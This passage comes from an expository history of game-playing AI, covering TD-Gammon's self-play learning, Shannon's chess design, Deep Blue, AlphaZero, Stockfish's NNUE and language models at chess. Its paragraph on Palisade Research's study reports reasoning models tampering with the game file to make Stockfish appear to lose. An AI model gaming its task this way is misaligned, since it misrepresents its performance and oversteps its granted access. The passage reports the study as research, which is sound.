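If the estimates are 0.50, 0.15, 0.28 and 0.07, White's equity is 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.28 − 0.14 = 0.38 points. The network scored every position the roll allowed. White moved to the position with the highest equity and Black to the one with the lowest.

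During training, the network chose the moves for both sides. After each move, it adjusted its weights by a rule called TD(λ), which the computer scientist Richard Sutton had published in 1988. For a single output, the rule is

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + … + λᵗ⁻¹∇Y₁).

- w stands for the weights, and t counts the plies since the start of the game.
- Yₜ is the network's estimate for the position at ply t, such as White's chance of an ordinary win.
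- α is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Tesauro used 0.1.
- ∇Yₜ is the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the estimate rises as that weight increases.
- λ is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how strongly a new estimate corrects the older ones. Tesauro used 0.7.

Suppose the network gives White a 0.55 chance of an ordinary win in the third position of a game and 0.65 in the fourth, a difference of 0.10. Suppose also that the gradients for one weight in the first, second and third positions are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The sum in brackets is then 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.49 × 0.10 = 0.489, and the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.489 = 0.00489. This slightly raises the estimates for all three earlier positions. If the fourth estimate had been 0.45, the weight would have fallen by the same amount.

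At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. If White wins an ordinary game after a final estimate of 0.90, the difference is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. These results are the program's only outside information about good play, and over many games that information spreads back through the estimates to earlier positions. With λ at 1, the program in effect adjusts each position's estimate toward the final result, and with λ at 0, only toward the next estimate. According to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, Tesauro later set λ to 0, which halved the computation and gave about the same quality of play.

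Unlike Samuel's checkers program, TD-Gammon began without hand-written features or a fixed value for extra pieces, so its first games were random and often lasted hundreds or thousands of plies. Within a few thousand games, it learned to hit blots, avoid leaving its own and occupy useful points. At this stage it gave each feature roughly the same value in every position. Later it learned how a feature's value depends on the position. For example, holding the 7 point is a useful block early on, but becomes a liability once a player's other checkers are home.

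### Self-play compared with expert examples

Tesauro could compare this method with imitating human experts. His earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade. It won all five of its matches at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, according to Game-AI Forum's *1st Computer Olympiad, Backgammon*. Tesauro also trained networks on more than 15,000 positions for which a human expert had chosen the best move, using the same raw inputs as TD-Gammon.

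He tested all of them against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems that beginners beat about 40% of the time and experts about 75%. The best self-taught network, with 40 hidden units and 200,000 training games, won 66.2% of its games. The best network trained on expert choices won 59.4%, and Neurogammon won 65%. In direct matches of 10,000 games, the self-taught network beat the expert-trained one by 55% to 45% and tied with Neurogammon.

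On a separate set of test positions, the expert-trained networks had agreed with the expert more often, so predicting an expert's moves and winning games were different skills. Tesauro suggested that the expert-trained networks copied a blocking style that led to complicated positions they could not judge, while the self-taught network learned to handle the positions that its own style produced. The Gammontool tests covered only part of the game, because Gammontool's own algorithm played for both sides once they had passed each other and could no longer hit or block. This hid a weakness of the self-taught network, which played this final race rather poorly.

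Training the largest network took two weeks on an IBM workstation. Tesauro's rough explanation for the number of games was that each result gives only one bit of information, or two with gammons, while several thousand weights probably need at least 4 to 8 bits each. Training should therefore take tens of thousands of games.

Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the inputs. In a shorter conference paper, also titled *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, he reported that a network with 80 hidden units, trained on over 300,000 games, won 73% of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. Every version of TD-Gammon from 1.0 on used such features. TD-Gammon therefore reached an intermediate level without human knowledge of strategy, but not the top level for which it is famous.

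### Why the dice helped

Self-play had often failed in other games, and Tesauro thought the dice were an important reason it worked in backgammon. They expose the network to a wide variety of positions, so it is less likely to settle into a bad strategy that succeeds only against itself. They also help games end. Pieces move backward only after a hit, so even random play eventually produces a winner, whereas random players in a game without dice might repeat the same moves forever. Finally, a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chances of winning only slightly. In chess, a small change can turn a win into a loss, and such abrupt changes are presumably harder for a network to learn.

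Dice also make learning noisier. If White rolls well, the next estimate rises, and the learning rule then raises the estimate for the previous position, even though White was only lucky. These errors average out over many games, but Tesauro suggested that averaging over all possible rolls might give the network a better target. He also suggested adding randomness when training programs for games without dice, as AlphaZero's developers later did in chess.

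Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that the nature of backgammon mattered more than temporal-difference learning. They trained a similar network, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, by a much simpler method. They started with a champion whose weights were all zero, and in each generation they added random noise to the champion's weights to produce a challenger. The two played pairs of games with the same dice and the sides reversed, and at first the challenger had to win three games out of four. If it did, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's. The small step limited the damage when a challenger won by luck.

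After 100,000 generations, this network won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert choices. Pollack and Blair's best networks won about 45%. When they repeated the original run ten times, only one network was competitive. All ten were competitive when the researchers based the number of wins a challenger needed on how often challengers were succeeding, instead of on a fixed schedule.

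To explain why such a weak method worked, Pollack and Blair measured how long games stay undecided. They collected 100 games for each move number and played out each position 200 times with different dice rolls. As long as the two sides could still hit each other, a player's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%, so the current move could affect the result in almost every position. In many other games, an early mistake can make the rest of the game hopeless, so a learner gets little information from the remaining moves.

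Pollack and Blair's result is good evidence that temporal-difference learning was not necessary for moderate play. The claim that their network was as good as Tesauro's from 1992 is less certain, because Tesauro had not tested his against PUBEVAL, and he disagreed with part of the comparison. Pollack and Blair did not claim to match the later versions of TD-Gammon. They also did not try their method on a similar game that is decided early, so their explanation for its success remains a conjecture.

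### Matches against people

TD-Gammon improved as Tesauro added training and search. From version 2.0 it looked two plies ahead. It first discarded unpromising moves, then considered the opponent's best reply with each of the 21 possible rolls and averaged the results, counting each non-double twice because it is twice as likely as a given double. The table shows the main versions, as listed in *TD-Gammon*, and their results against leading players. The last column gives the average result per game and the range of long-run averages compatible with it.

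| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Plies of search | Games against people | Net points | Points per game (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (1991) | 40 | 200,000 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 1.0 (1991) | 80 | 300,000 | 1 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 (−1.08 to +0.57) |
| 2.0 (1992) | 80 | 800,000 | 2 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 (−1.14 to +0.77) |
| 2.1 (1993) | 80 | 1.5 million | 2 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 (−0.95 to +0.90) |
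| 3.0 (1995) | 80 | 1.5 million | 3 | one 25-point match | won | – |
| 3.1 (1998) | 160 | over 6 million | 3 | 100 | −8 | −0.08 (−0.67 to +0.51) |

The ranges are far too wide to show that the losses per game shrank steadily until 1993, as they seem to. The ranges are based on a standard deviation of about 3 points for a single game with doubling, a rough figure that fits long series of money games fairly well. Over n games, the 95% margin on the average is 1.96 × 3/√n. For 40 games this is 0.93 points per game, so version 2.1 could have been much worse or much better than its opponent, the former world champion Bill Robertie. Even BKG, at the strength Robertie estimated for it, could have come within a point of him over 40 games with a little luck. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points per game would take about 3,500 games.

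Even the 1998 series was much too short for that. TD-Gammon played 100 games against Malcolm Davis, who had also faced version 1.0, and lost by 8 points. In one game, it made a bad double and lost 32 points. Later analysis estimated that the double lost only about 0.9 points on average, so most of the 32-point loss came from the dice. It would be wrong to leave out the whole game and declare TD-Gammon the winner by 24 points.

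### Rollouts as a better measure

A match gives one result per game, but players make many decisions in each. *Confidence intervals for PR*, an analysis of errors in play, counts about 230 decisions per player in an average 17-point match. Experts can judge these decisions with rollouts, in which a program plays out a position repeatedly with different dice. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) explains that the program uses the same method to choose moves for both sides, and that the average number of points won or lost estimates the position's equity. The difference in equity between two candidate moves is the amount a player loses, on average, by choosing the worse one.

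Averaging many games removes most of the luck. If the sides are equally strong, there is no doubling, and a quarter of the games end in gammons, the result of a single game has a variance of 0.75 × 1² + 0.25 × 2² = 1.75, or a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The average of 10,000 games has a standard error of only 0.013 points. Rollouts can therefore identify errors too small to detect from a match score, though in the early 1990s analyzing a single decision usually took several hours of computing.

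Playing more games in a rollout does not correct for the program's mistakes, but Tesauro reported that these mattered less than one might expect. Experts trusted rollouts by intermediate-level programs for most ordinary positions, though less for doubling decisions. Errors that affect both candidate moves partly cancel, as they do when TD-Gammon chooses its moves. Rollouts can still favour a player who evaluates positions similarly to the program running them, which is a reason for caution when one neural network is used to grade another.

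With that reservation, rollouts gave a clearer comparison than the scores. According to *TD-Gammon*, version 2.1 lost an average of 0.163 points per game through errors in moving checkers in the 1993 games, and Robertie lost 0.188. Through doubling errors, they lost another 0.013 and 0.081 respectively. Overall, TD-Gammon was better by 0.093 points per game, although it had lost the series by a point. Robertie thought it would be the favourite against any human in a long session, partly because it never got tired or careless. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, analysed dozens of its games and considered its judgement of complex positions far better than his own. He still saw an advantage for people in some technical positions that reward calculation.

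### New ideas about the opening

TD-Gammon also changed how people played. Players number the points from their own end of the board, so a checker on the 24 point has the farthest to go. For 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This play, called slotting, risks a hit, but if the opponent misses, the player can quickly build a strong position. TD-Gammon instead preferred to split the two rearmost checkers by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point.

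In 1992, Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured splitting over slotting. A few leading players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared. Because TD-Gammon had supplied both the idea and the rollout, the tournament results were a useful but noisy outside check. In 2006, however, slotting reappeared for rolls of 2-1.

Another example came from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He used two to hit a blot and two to form a block on his 7 point, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon would have made the same hit but then moved two checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. Its rollout scored this play nearly a tenth of a point higher than Sylvester's. Most experts accepted the result and concluded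 that they had undervalued the 17 point.

### From champion level to superhuman

TD-Gammon had reached champion level by 1993, and the rollouts suggested that it was slightly better than Robertie. The 1998 series against Davis provided stronger evidence. Version 3.1 lost only 0.050 points per game to errors in moving checkers, while Davis lost 0.183. If the two had been equally good at doubling, this difference would have given TD-Gammon about a 67% chance of finishing ahead over 100 games and 92% over 1,000. Its doubling was still weak, though, because Tesauro had trained the network without it and added a formula for it afterwards. The late 1990s are therefore a reasonable date for superhuman checker play, but the 1998 series does not settle whether TD-Gammon was superhuman at the complete game.

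IBM kept the network's weights secret, though Pollack and Blair noted that it used them to help sell its OS/2 operating system. Other developers built on the published method. *the neural net backgammon programs*, an online guide, lists JellyFish, mloner and Snowie among the programs that TD-Gammon inspired. *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016) described eXtreme Gammon, GNU Backgammon and Snowie as the best backgammon players on the planet. That judgement fits the earlier rollouts, but it does not rank today's strongest programs.

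People also came to measure their own play against these programs. GNU Backgammon grades players by their average error per move, which it calculates from its own evaluations. An average between 0.005 and 0.010 counts as "world class", and anything lower as "extra-terrestrial".

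## Chess, from Shannon's design to engines no human can match

Chess lacks the compulsory captures that shorten a game of checkers and the dice that helped TD-Gammon learn. For most of fifty years, chess programs improved mainly by searching faster. Their basic design goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described how a computer could play before anyone had run a chess program.

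### Shannon's two strategies

Assuming about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side, Shannon counted 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play. A machine that calculated one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The program would therefore have to stop early and estimate, and Shannon offered this evaluation function as an illustration:

score = material − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × mobility

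Each term is White's total minus Black's. In the material term, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, and the king is worth 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else. The second term counts doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and mobility is the number of legal moves. If White has won a knight for two pawns, has one more isolated pawn than Black and has eight more legal moves, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, or a little more than the value of a pawn.

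Such a formula is useless in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to take White's queen in return, the formula puts White nine points ahead for a single ply. Shannon wanted the program to apply it only to quiet positions.

Shannon distinguished two ways of searching. A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about 10⁹ evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move even at a very optimistic million evaluations per second. A type B program follows forcing lines further, perhaps to ten moves, and discards moves that do not seem worth exploring. He favoured type B because people play that way. In an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master chose a move after considering 16 variations and only 44 positions.

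### Why searching everything won

An early type A program at Los Alamos searched every move four plies deep on a simplified 6-by-6 board in 12 minutes and beat weak players. A type B program on an IBM 704, which searched only selected moves, looked four plies ahead in full chess in 8 minutes and played like a passable amateur, according to UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997). Type B remained more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger, according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*.

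Shannon had made his estimate without knowing about alpha-beta search. With 30 moves in every position and perfect move ordering, a six-ply search needs only 2 × 30³ − 1 = 53,999 evaluations, which Shannon's hypothetical computer would finish in about a twentieth of a second instead of 16 minutes. Alpha-beta also chooses the same move as the full search, whereas a type B program can discard the best move.

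Shannon himself warned that the screening should not throw out moves that merely look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, because these are often very strong. Even a rule that keeps the right move 95% of the time would keep all the right moves in an eight-ply line only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Nobody could write a reliable enough rule, but faster computers made deeper searches possible.

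Searching deeper also improved play by a fairly predictable amount. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other at different search depths. Each extra ply added very roughly 200 rating points, with smaller gains at greater depths. These games probably exaggerated the benefit, since the deeper version searched nearly everything its opponent did and then looked further ahead.

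When moves are searched in the ideal order, each extra ply multiplies the work by about √35, or six. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalled that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine of Belle's class ran a thousand times faster. That speedup would therefore add just under four plies. At 200 rating points per ply, it would raise a program from master level to somewhere above the world champion.

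### How Deep Blue worked

Feng-hsiung Hsu began the project that led to Deep Blue as a student at Carnegie Mellon University and continued it at IBM with Murray Campbell and, later, Joseph Hoane. Their first machines used a chip that only generated moves. The chip for Deep Blue took more than three years to design. It had over a million transistors, compared with 36,000 in the earlier chip, and could generate moves, evaluate positions and run an alpha-beta search by itself.

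Campbell, Hoane and Hsu described the complete machine in *Deep Blue* (2002). The 1997 version had 480 chess chips attached to 30 ordinary processors, and it searched in three layers. One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched several plies more. The chips then searched the last four or five plies and followed captures until the position was quiet.

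Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so 480 of them could in theory examine about a billion. They averaged 126 million in the 1997 match because the processors could not keep all the chips busy. Alpha-beta is hard to divide among many processors, since the result for one move often shows that the work on another was unnecessary. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) put Deep Blue at 200 million positions per second and Garry Kasparov, the world champion, at two positions per second. Deep Blue typically reached the higher speed in quiet positions, where the work was easier to divide.

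In three minutes Deep Blue searched all lines to an average of about 12 plies, and it used search extensions to follow some forcing lines to more than twice that depth. When one move in a position was clearly better than all the others, the program treated it as nearly forced and gave the line some credit towards a deeper search. Once a line had enough credit, the program searched it further. Deep Blue was thus a type A program with part of type B added, because it searched promising lines more deeply but did not discard the other moves.

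The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, including pinned pieces, weak pawns, rooks on useful files and exposed kings. The team set most of the values by hand, with help from grandmasters. Because the function was part of the chip, checking for a complicated pattern took little time, whereas doing so in software would have slowed the search.

Grandmasters, led by Joel Benjamin, also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Outside this book, Deep Blue could use a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games to give a bonus to moves that strong players had chosen often and successfully. For the endgame, it had databases of all positions with five or fewer pieces and some with six.

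### Kasparov's two matches

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. The machine then had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions per second. It won the opening game, the first time a program had beaten a reigning world champion at the normal tournament pace, but Kasparov won three of the next five games, drew the other two, and won the match 4–2.

For the rematch in New York in May 1997, the team redesigned the chip and added evaluation patterns, some to address weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. In the sixth, he let Deep Blue sacrifice a knight in a well-known opening line and resigned after 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match 3.5 to 2.5, thirty years later than the best-known early forecast of a computer champion had predicted.

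Kasparov's most serious complaint concerned the second game. Deep Blue could have invaded with its queen and won pawns, as programs of the time usually would have, but it made quiet moves that left Kasparov with no counterplay. He suspected that a strong player had intervened and asked for the machine's logs. IBM denied any intervention and later published the logs. The developers explained that the program had at first rated the queen move highest, but the move's score fell as the search went deeper, and the program used extra time to search for a better one.

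IBM controlled the logs, so the logs could not prove much to a sceptic. Later programs choose the same moves on ordinary computers, which is better evidence that no human had intervened. Deep Blue also made a mistake near the end of that game, and analysts soon found that Kasparov could probably have forced a draw by checking the king forever instead of resigning. A grandmaster secretly guiding the machine might well have noticed the mistake. In his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), Kasparov largely withdrew the accusation, though he remained critical of IBM's conduct.

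Kasparov's complaints about the conditions have more merit. The IBM team could study hundreds of his games, while he had seen none by the new machine. The team could also change the program between games. IBM replied that the rules, which Kasparov had accepted, permitted this, and that human players also consult their assistants between games. Both points are true, but a human opponent at world-championship level would have had a public record to study. IBM then retired Deep Blue without another match, so Kasparov never got to look for weaknesses in a machine he now knew.

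Even under perfect conditions, six games would have been too few to establish which player was stronger. Only three had a winner, and if two players are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning at least two of three decisive games. The match showed that Deep Blue had reached champion level, but not that it would be the favourite in a long match. Kasparov's loss in the last game also owed a good deal to his choice of opening.

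### When programs became superhuman

Other programs provided the missing evidence over the next decade, most of them on much cheaper hardware.

| Date | Human player | Program | Score for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| January–February 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| June 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | 5.5–0.5 |
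| November–December 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–2 |
| March 2007 | Jaan Ehlvest | Rybka, giving a pawn | 5.5–2.5 |
| January 2016 | Hikaru Nakamura | Komodo, giving various handicaps | 2.5–1.5 |

The matches of 2002 and 2003 add up to 9–9, about what one would expect if the programs were at champion level and no higher. Hydra did much better against Adams, one of the world's top ten players, winning five games and drawing one. An equal opponent would win all five decisive games only about 3% of the time. Kramnik was the reigning world champion when he lost in 2006, but he lost only two games, one of them by overlooking a checkmate on the next move. Taken alone, that match is hardly stronger evidence than Kasparov's.

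The handicap matches are more convincing, because a program that can beat a grandmaster after starting a pawn down must be much stronger in an even game. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires, with a performance rating of about 2900. That was higher than any human's official rating has ever been, though the program faced much weaker opposition than a world champion does. Chess programs probably became superhuman around 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's win, and by 2009 they almost certainly were.

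### AlphaZero's guided search

The best chess programs of the following decade, usually called engines, still resembled Deep Blue in design. Stockfish, a free engine written by volunteers, combined alpha-beta search with an evaluation function made of handcrafted features. In December 2017, DeepMind announced a program that had taught itself chess and beaten Stockfish. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018).

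AlphaZero started from the rules alone, with no human games or handcrafted features. Its single neural network takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability, which reflects how promising the move looks before any search. The network also estimates the result as a value between −1 and +1, where +1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. TD-Gammon's network had estimated only the result.

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It consists of many simulations, each of which begins at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. In each position on the way, it chooses the move with the highest

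Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

- Q is the average value of the simulations that have taken this move so far.
- P is the network's probability for the move.
- N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that then took this move.
- c controls how much the search explores. It rises slowly with N.

Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves, and c is 1. The first move has Q = 0.30, P = 0.6 and 80 visits, so its score is 0.30 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.37. The second has Q = 0.20, P = 0.3 and 19 visits, so its score is 0.20 + 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.35. The network gave the third a low P of 0.1, and its single visit returned a value of 0, so its score is 0 + 0.1 × 10/2 = 0.50. The next simulation therefore tries the third move. If the value is 0 again, the move's score drops to 0.33 and the search returns to the first move.

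When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes that value in the average for each move along the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits. Unlike a type B program, which drops some moves for good, this search gives a move with a low probability few visits at first and more if those turn out well.

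The same search supplies the training data. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, choosing moves in proportion to their visits, and stores the positions. It then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the final result, v is the value the network had predicted, π is the share of visits that each move received in the search, and p is the network's probability for that move. The last term keeps the weights θ small (its c is a separate constant). If White won the game and the network had given White a value of 0.4, the first term is 0.6² = 0.36, and training raises the estimate. If the search gave two moves 70% and 30% of the visits while the network had given each 50%, the second term is 0.69. It would fall to its minimum of 0.61 if the network also said 70% and 30%.

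This works because looking ahead usually improves on the network's initial estimates. The network learns to predict the search's results, so the next search starts from better estimates. Samuel had used the same idea in checkers to learn the value of positions, and here it was extended to the choice of moves as well. Chess has no dice to vary the games, so the developers added random noise to the move probabilities during self-play.

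Training for chess took about nine hours, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four. But 5,000 of Google's specialised processors were generating games in parallel, and a single one would have needed about five years. Silver and colleagues trained separate copies for Go and for shogi, or Japanese chess, with the same network design and nearly the same settings, and each copy beat the leading program in its game. Shogi is a much larger game than chess, with about 10⁷¹ positions compared with 10⁴⁷, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

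### The dispute over the match with Stockfish

DeepMind first announced AlphaZero's chess results in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, and Stockfish ran on 64 threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched.

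Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to nearly all of this in comments that Doggers published in *AlphaZero Chess*. He said that a fixed minute per move wasted the considerable effort developers had put into making Stockfish spend more time at critical moments. The version was also a year old, had far too little memory for so many threads, and had not been properly tested with that number. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* reported that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had no opening book, though he did not think a book would have changed the winner.

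Most of these objections did not apply to the later matches. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the main computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's 64% score in 2017 corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and its 57.5% in the longer match to about 52. The fairer conditions therefore roughly halved its apparent advantage, though chance in the 100-game match could explain some of the drop. Luck cannot explain the remaining lead, since AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

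The hardware is harder to compare. AlphaZero needed thousands of processors only for training, although Nakamura had complained that Stockfish was playing against a supercomputer. In the matches it used a single machine with four of them, each about as fast at running a neural network as a high-end graphics card of the time. Stockfish could not use such chips, and AlphaZero would have been far too slow without them. Giving both programs the same hardware would therefore have favoured one of them, whichever kind the organisers chose. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million.

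DeepMind ran all these matches itself and never released AlphaZero or entered it in a public tournament. The best independent confirmation came from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built from the published method and trained on their own computers. In 2019 it beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main public contest for engines.

AlphaZero also played differently. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who studied thousands of its games, noticed that its pieces "swarm around the opponent's king", according to DeepMind's *AlphaZero*. The program readily gave up pieces for advantages that appeared only much later. Handcrafted evaluations are poor at judging such sacrifices, because they count the lost piece at once and may have no feature for what the player gets in return.

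### A small network inside Stockfish

Stockfish's developers kept the fast alpha-beta search and replaced the evaluation function. In August 2020 they added NNUE, an efficiently updatable neural network that shogi programmers had invented. A network as large as AlphaZero's would have slowed Stockfish far too much. NNUE is small, and it runs quickly on an ordinary processor because a move changes only a few of its inputs.

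In the first version, each input stood for one piece on one square, together with the position of a king. The first layer of the network adds up the weights for all the inputs that apply, and Stockfish stores these sums. If a knight moves from f3 to e5, the program subtracts the weights for a knight on f3 and adds those for a knight on e5, without looking at the other pieces. If a stored sum is 2.0 and the two weights are 0.4 and 0.9, the new sum is 2.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 2.5. A king move requires more work, because every input on that side depends on where the king stands. The later layers are small enough to compute from scratch each time.

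The developers trained this network on millions of positions that Stockfish had already scored with a search of moderate depth, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. The network thus learned to judge at a glance what the old evaluation needed a search to find. It roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine per second, but the engine still gained at least 80 Elo points, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki. The first release with the network, Stockfish 12, won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against the previous version. (In a game pair, each engine plays the same opening once with each colour.)

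For a while Stockfish used both handcrafted and neural-network evaluation. In February 2024, Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handcrafted one, ending a line of work that had begun with Shannon's formula. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, learned its evaluation from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. The leading alpha-beta engine therefore learns from a descendant of AlphaZero, but still uses the kind of search that AlphaZero had seemed to make obsolete. Deep search and learned evaluation were compatible in chess all along, but it was difficult to make a good network fast enough to use at millions of positions per second.

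### The gap between engines and the world champion

In early December 2026, world champion Gukesh Dommaraju is defending his title in Geneva against Javokhir Sindarov. After ten games, Sindarov leads by two points with four to play (ChessBase, *World Championship Game 10*, 2026). Neither would have a realistic chance against a leading engine. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then one of the world's best players, said in 2017 that he "wouldn't even dream of winning one game against Stockfish", referring to the version that had just lost to AlphaZero.

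Stockfish has improved a great deal since. On the Computer Chess Index (2026), version 18 is 395 points above version 11 in fast games but only 225 points above in the slowest. With more time to calculate, the weaker version makes fewer losing mistakes, so more games end in draws. In its developers' tests, version 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

The exact gap to the champion is harder to state. Engines on rating lists play only each other, so their ratings need not match those of the international federation, and there are too few recent games between people and engines at even odds to connect the two scales. In February 2026, *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) listed Stockfish 18 at 3612, while the highest official human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. If the scales did match, the 730-point difference would give the engine an expected score of 98.5%, so Carlsen at his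 best could expect about three draws in 100 games.

Superhuman chess no longer requires a supercomputer. Stockfish 18's developers say it is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. On the best hardware, it can examine more than 500 million positions per second, about four times Deep Blue's average, and it evaluates each one far better than Deep Blue did.

### Language models at chess

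General language models are trained to predict text, and only a small part of that text is about chess. Unless they can run other software, they have to track the board from the list of moves or a written description, and they sometimes produce illegal moves. *LLM CHESS* (2025), by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, tested more than 50 models against an opponent that moved at random. Many could not win consistently, and some often failed to finish a game because they did not follow the instructions for submitting moves.

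In August 2025 Google's platform Kaggle held a knockout chess tournament for eight leading language models, which had no access to chess engines. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts, and Kimi K2 lost all four of its games against OpenAI's o3 this way, each within eight moves. In the final, o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 four games to none. Carlsen, who was commentating, guessed from a few games that o3 played at about the level of a person rated 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800, which are both ratings of casual players.

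The transformer architecture behind language models does not prevent strong chess play. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million games in which Stockfish had scored the possible moves. Without looking ahead, it reached a rating of 2895 in online blitz games against people. Online blitz ratings run higher than official ones, but this was clearly far beyond what o3 showed a year later. The network was trained only on chess, using billions of scored positions, while the chess material in a general model's training data is mostly game records and commentary of very mixed quality.

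A model that can use a computer may be able to win without playing good chess. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish and gave them access to the machine running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it, for example by overwriting the file that held the position so that Stockfish appeared to be losing. Older models did so only after the researchers hinted that ordinary play would not work. A win under such conditions is not evidence of chess skill, so a test has to specify which tools are allowed and check how the model won.

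By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ratings on Kaggle's permanent leaderboard. Those ratings come from games among language models, so they cannot be compared with human ratings. Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones, and the 2025 estimates do not show the limit of how well a general model can play.

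## Go, poker and Stratego, where search alone was not enough

Chess suits look-ahead because a search of a few million positions covers the important lines, and a simple count of the pieces already gives a usable score. Neither is true of Go. In poker and Stratego, the program can't determine the exact position it is searching from. StarCraft combines these obstacles, and each of the three games shows one of them more clearly.

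### Why chess methods failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search of eight plies needs 2 × 250⁴ − 1 evaluations, or about 7.8 billion. That is about 2,600 times as many as in chess, and eight plies cover only a small part of a game that often lasts more than 200.

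Nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go. All stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may depend on another stone on the far side of the board. From 2006, instead of evaluating a position directly, programs finished the game from that position many times with quick, partly random moves and counted how often each side won. Programs using this method reached strong amateur level. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida, but only with a handicap of four extra stones at the start.

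### AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used neural networks to select moves and evaluate positions.

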